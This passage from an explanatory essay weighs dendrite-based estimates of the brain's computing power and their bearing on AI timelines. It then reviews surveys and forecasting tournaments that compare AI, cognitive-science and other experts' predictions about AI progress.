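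Two adjustments lower the figure, but not by much. The first is to count only the cortex, which gives about 3 × 10²⁰. By Shapira and colleagues' count, the cortex has only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons, and most of the rest are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a few short dendrites. The second is to skip silent inputs, because the copying network does its whole calculation every millisecond even when most inputs are silent. The first layer would then need almost no computation, but the other six would still need 3.4 million operations, so this saves less than two thirds.

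### Why the figure may be far too high

Beniaguev and colleagues call their network's size an upper bound. A smaller network might copy the cell equally well, since their training could have missed it and they tried only two kinds of design. They released their data so that others could look for a copy that takes less computation.

The shape of dendrites is also a reason to expect that modeling them takes less computation. Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and later the head of Anthropic, pointed out to Carlsmith that dendrites form a tree, so signals from different branches can combine only where the branches meet. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and applies a function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each with its own function, the branches need 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOP and the cell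 body another 20, for a total of 1,120. This turns the neuron into a two-layer network with only 11% more computation. Even with one branch for every input, the computation would rise only about elevenfold.

This argument depends on the model already doing one FLOP per input at every time step. If a model otherwise does FLOPs only for spikes that arrive, recalculating hundreds of branches every millisecond could increase the FLOPs it needs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. But the estimate for the whole brain would still be no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

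It is also unclear how closely a machine has to copy a neuron to do the neuron's job. Poirazi's two-layer model predicted how often a cell fired on average, while the Jerusalem network predicted each spike to the millisecond, which is much harder. Some brain circuits rely on precise timing, such as the one owls use to locate sounds. In other cases, a simple formula may be enough. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to use complicated events in its dendrites to multiply, which a computer can do in one step. Carlsmith adds that predicting a system can take more computing power than the system itself provides, as when a supercomputer predicts a hurricane.

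Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing whether neurons use this complexity by trying to teach a single neuron to classify handwritten digits, since a seven-layer network can do so. Success would be strong evidence for the higher estimate. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical the experiment would work.

The target was a simulated neuron, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Nobody can yet reliably control thousands of inputs to a real neuron and record its response, so the simulation may leave out something important. It may also exaggerate what dendrites do in living animals, since the researchers used random inputs. Makarov and colleagues report that recent experiments in living animals found isolated events in single branches to be much rarer than earlier work on brain slices had suggested. But researchers who recorded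 from rats in 2017 found dendritic spikes five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body. Spikes use energy, so dendritic spikes are probably useful.

Neurons are also noisy. The probability that a synapse releases its transmitter when a spike arrives can be below 10%, and a neuron's voltage has an estimated precision of only about 6 or 7 bits, compared with 32 in a standard FLOP. Using less precise numbers would simplify each operation without reducing the number of operations. More importantly, a brain that works despite this noise probably doesn't depend on the exact timing of every spike, so a model needn't reproduce it. However, dendritic branches with a threshold may help the neuron filter out noise, as one simulation found. That would be a reason to include branches in a model, but not to reproduce the neuron's activity millisecond by millisecond.

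The strongest objection is that the brain lacks the energy for that many useful operations. The brain's fuel is a molecule called ATP. Carlsmith calculates that if each useful operation takes at least one ATP molecule, the brain can do at most about 10²⁰ a second. The copying network's 2 × 10²¹ operations a second is 20 times that, so on this assumption most of them don't correspond to anything useful in the cell.

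Carlsmith still thought dendrites were probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to model when a neuron fires. He put little weight on the 2 × 10²¹ figure, but he took the study as a sign that neurons might be more complex than simple models of them.

### Dendrites in artificial networks

If dendrites make neurons more powerful, adding something like them to artificial units might improve neural networks. *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's press release on the journal version of the species comparison, expresses the hope that the findings will inspire AI built from more powerful units. A fair test must compare networks with the same number of connections, because a unit with more branches also has more inputs.

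In 2025 Spyridon Chavlis and Poirazi reported that dendrite-like units let networks learn accurately with substantially fewer connections. In *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues, including Poirazi, questioned the reason for such gains. They replaced the units of a standard image classifier with units that had 4, 16 or 64 branches, and reduced the number of units to keep the number of connections the same. For example, a layer of eight ordinary units with eight inputs each has 64 connections, as does a layer of four units with four branches each and four inputs per branch.

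On ImageNet, the standard set of photographs, the networks with branches were about as accurate as ordinary ones, as long as they had at least a quarter of the standard network's units. This was still true after the researchers removed 85% of the connections, and they reached similar conclusions with Transformers and speech recognition. They attribute the gains in earlier studies mainly to sparse connections, since each branch received only some of the inputs. One branch in their design can do as much as one ordinary unit, so a unit with 16 branches is like 16 ordinary units that share an output.

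They did find an advantage in communication. A layer with fewer units sends fewer numbers to the next layer, and fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Dendrites might help explain how the brain runs on 20 watts, and they might make AI cheaper to run. Four of the ten authors are inventors on related patents, which is a reason to be cautious about the savings but not about the finding that accuracy did not improve.

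These artificial branches are much simpler than real ones. They have no NMDA receptors and don't respond to the timing of inputs, so the experiment doesn't show that real dendrites add no computing power. But if real branches work roughly like these, a neuron's computing power depends mostly on its number of synapses, which the simple estimate already includes.

### From dendrites to dates

The research on dendrites is evidence that cortical neurons do more than add up their inputs, and that counting neurons is a poor way to measure a brain's computing power. It gives some reason to prefer the upper part of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but is only weak evidence for 10²¹ FLOP/s.

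Even the extreme figure would not move an AI forecast very far. It is about 2 million times Carlsmith's best guess, or 6.3 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has recently grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, and at that rate closing the gap would take about six years. At Cotra's slower forecast of 3.6 times a year, it would take about eleven. A forecaster who believed the figure and thought AI needed as much computation as the brain would have reason to add those years to their forecast.

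But there is little evidence that AI needs that much computation. Llama 3.1 converses fluently using some 80 million times less than the dendrite estimate for the brain. If that estimate is right, machines can already do much of what people do with a tiny fraction of the brain's computation, so the brain's total is a poor guide to what the rest will take. If it is wrong, there is no reason to add the extra years to a forecast.

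## Surveys and tournaments that compare experts by field

Surveys and tournaments avoid some of the bias in a list of well-known cases, because the organisers collect everyone's answers before anybody knows the outcome. They could show whether people who study minds and brains forecast AI better than others, but the best-known ones include few such people or don't report their answers separately.

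Research on expert forecasting in other subjects gives little reason to expect a large advantage for cognitive scientists or neuroscientists. In 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock published an analysis of more than 80,000 forecasts about politics and economics, which he had collected from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the experts did about as well as chance and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-read outsiders, and experts who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

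Tetlock later helped run a team in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Its organisers ranked thousands of volunteers by accuracy, and the top 2% in each year became known as "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) notes that they stayed ahead in later years. But the tournament's questions were about geopolitics, so their record doesn't show that they can forecast AI.

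### A comparison that went wrong

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive to compare AI experts with non-experts. They reported that the two groups' predictions were indistinguishable. In both groups, the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts and non-experts was based on a mistake. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, AI Impacts explained that the database did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a date. It labelled 62 predictions "expert authority", which seems to have meant that the forecaster relied on an expert's intuition, their own or someone else's, without giving further reasons. Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared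 in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error.

AI Impacts then sorted an edited version of the database by occupation. The table combines the median dates in AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* with a count that Armstrong made of how far ahead each group's predictions lay:

| Group | Median date, predictions since 2000 | 10 to 25 years ahead (%) | Over 75 years ahead (%) |
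|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54 | 8 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27 | 23 |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 2101 | 13 | 50 |

The groups differ by as much as 70 years. The differences may reflect knowledge or who chooses to enter each field, since people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The samples are small, and Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The database has no group for cognitive scientists or neuroscientists, so any who did not work on AI were presumably counted under "everyone else".

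### Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked respondents for their discipline. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 replies. Of these, 107 came from computer science, 20 from philosophy, 14 from psychology or cognitive science, and three from biology or neuroscience. The list of disciplines did not include linguistics. Respondents estimated the year by which there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

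| Group | Replies | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 |

Müller and Bostrom reported the dates by group, not by discipline. The closest substitute for cognitive scientists is the group from the philosophy conference, who were mostly theorists and often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. Their median was two years from that of the most cited AI authors. This suggests that an interest in theory did not change people's dates much, but the sample may have left out the strongest sceptics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the conference, refused to answer and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied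 and got three more answers, too few to show whether the sample had left out the strongest sceptics.

The survey also asked which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first, chosen by 48%. Integrated cognitive architectures, such as Soar and ACT-R, and algorithms from computational neuroscience followed with 42% each. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%.

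The three approaches that have since produced language models therefore ranked below the three that depend most on the study of minds and brains. The ranking can't be settled until the machine in question is built, but so far it looks wrong. Cognitive scientists can't have caused most of the error. About 81 people chose cognitive science, and only 17 respondents came from psychology, cognitive science, biology or neuroscience, so at least about 64 votes came from other fields, probably mostly from computer scientists.

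### What language researchers thought was missing

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on language technology, or natural language processing (NLP). They were evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The 327 people included in the results had each co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, and made up about 5% of those eligible. The paper describes them by research topic, employer and seniority, but not by whether they had trained as linguists or computer scientists.

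Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, and then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree:

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve any important problem in language technology | 17 |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure, based on linguistic theory | 50 |
| Some important problems will require strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, such as universal grammar or symbolic systems | 51 |
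| At least one of the five most cited systems in 2030 will probably take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science | 61 |

Respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree with the statement about scaling, so many of them thought they were opposing a popular view, when few people held it. The last result especially surprised Michael and colleagues, because they thought the most cited systems of 2022 took little from cognitive science beyond rough ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all much more than 50 years old.

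Half of these researchers claimed that AI needs certain built-in representations, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn's readers did. The claim has done badly, since language models lack these representations and now do most of what the field was trying to achieve. It is hard to refute outright, because it has no date and would be true if even "some" important problem could not be solved without them. The statement about scaling is also unresolved, because a defender could argue that the reinforcement learning companies have since added is an existing technique.

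Michael and colleagues also found that 82% of respondents wanted the field to draw more on insights from neighbouring disciplines, including cognitive science. Agreement was 85% in universities and 68% in companies. Company researchers may have had better judgement, since companies built the leading models, but people may also choose employers based on what they already believe about scaling.

### The 2022 tournament

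Surveys like these collect opinions that nobody can score yet, but some of the probabilities collected in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which now have known outcomes.

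Those about AI include four on its results in well-known tests. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU consists of exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual result:

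| Question | Domain experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0 | 7.2 |
| QuALITY | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| Average | 24.6 | 9.7 |

One common way to score a probability is to square its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. On the Olympiad, the experts' 8.6% would score (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% would score (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95. The experts did better, but both groups did far worse than a forecast of 50% would have.

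Knowledge of AI may not explain the experts' advantage, because experts also expected more progress than superforecasters in climate technology, and there it made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Experts may expect more progress in their own field than outsiders do, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the field moves fast and less accurate when it doesn't. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

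Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. The result therefore doesn't show that the rules would have beaten the forecasters on the four AI tests, where the rule that assumed no change must have done badly.

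The institute's summary doesn't divide the experts by academic field, so readers can't tell from it whether any cognitive scientists took part or how they scored. The longer-term questions haven't resolved yet. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, co-author of the survey of 170, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Machine-learning researchers as the baseline

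A cognitive scientist's underestimate of AI is worth attributing to cognitive science only if people building AI at the time were forecasting better. Their record is mixed. Müller and Bostrom report a survey from a 2006 conference that marked the fiftieth anniversary of AI research and included many prominent AI researchers. Of the 123 attendees who answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said never.

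*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of the field, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from a similar survey the year before. Such a large shift in one year is hard to explain unless progress in between had surprised many respondents.

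The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the question was about automating every occupation, rather than outperforming people at every task, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116. In the journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research, not necessarily in forecasting it.

The Forecasting Research Institute started a monthly panel of 339 experts in June 2025. Murphy and colleagues divide them into computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and people who work on policy, with no category for cognitive science, neuroscience or linguistics. Differences between the four groups' forecasts were small and rarely statistically significant, although individuals disagreed widely. Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's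 own uncertainty for the other 49%.

The panel's forecast for mathematics already looks far too low, though it won't formally resolve until 2030. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By September 2026 AI had saturated the harder fourth tier. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 report on the panel, says recent results on such tests suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

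In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published new forecasts of when AGI will arrive, defining AGI as AI that does better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

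### The missing comparison

None of these surveys and tournaments scores cognitive scientists, neuroscientists or linguists as a group on AI questions whose answers are now known. The 312 neuroscientists who gave dates for brain emulation were not forecasting AI, and their median dates are still in the future.

Müller and Bostrom published their raw data, so the forecasts of their 14 psychologists and cognitive scientists could be analyzed separately, but the result would mean little. The standard deviation of the dates in the whole survey was 153 years, because a few people gave very distant ones. With that spread, the mean of 14 answers would have a standard error of about 41 years (153 ÷ √14). A median would be more stable, but it would still depend on a handful of people. Psychologists who attend AI conferences are also probably not typical of their field.

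The surveys show that doubts about scaling, and the belief that cognitive science could lead to general AI, were common among AI researchers until at least 2022. They also give a baseline for judging individual forecasts. A psychologist who in 2022 gave AI a 10% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 would have been slightly more accurate than the domain experts, who gave 8.6%, and much more accurate than the superforecasters, who gave 2.3%. The same forecast would have looked sceptical a few years later.

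A direct comparison would be easy to set up. The organisers would ask perhaps a hundred cognitive scientists and neuroscientists, and as many machine-learning researchers, the same questions about results due within a year or two. They should also compare both groups with a rule that extends the current trend, since the forecasters in the 2022 tournament did not beat one despite their expertise.
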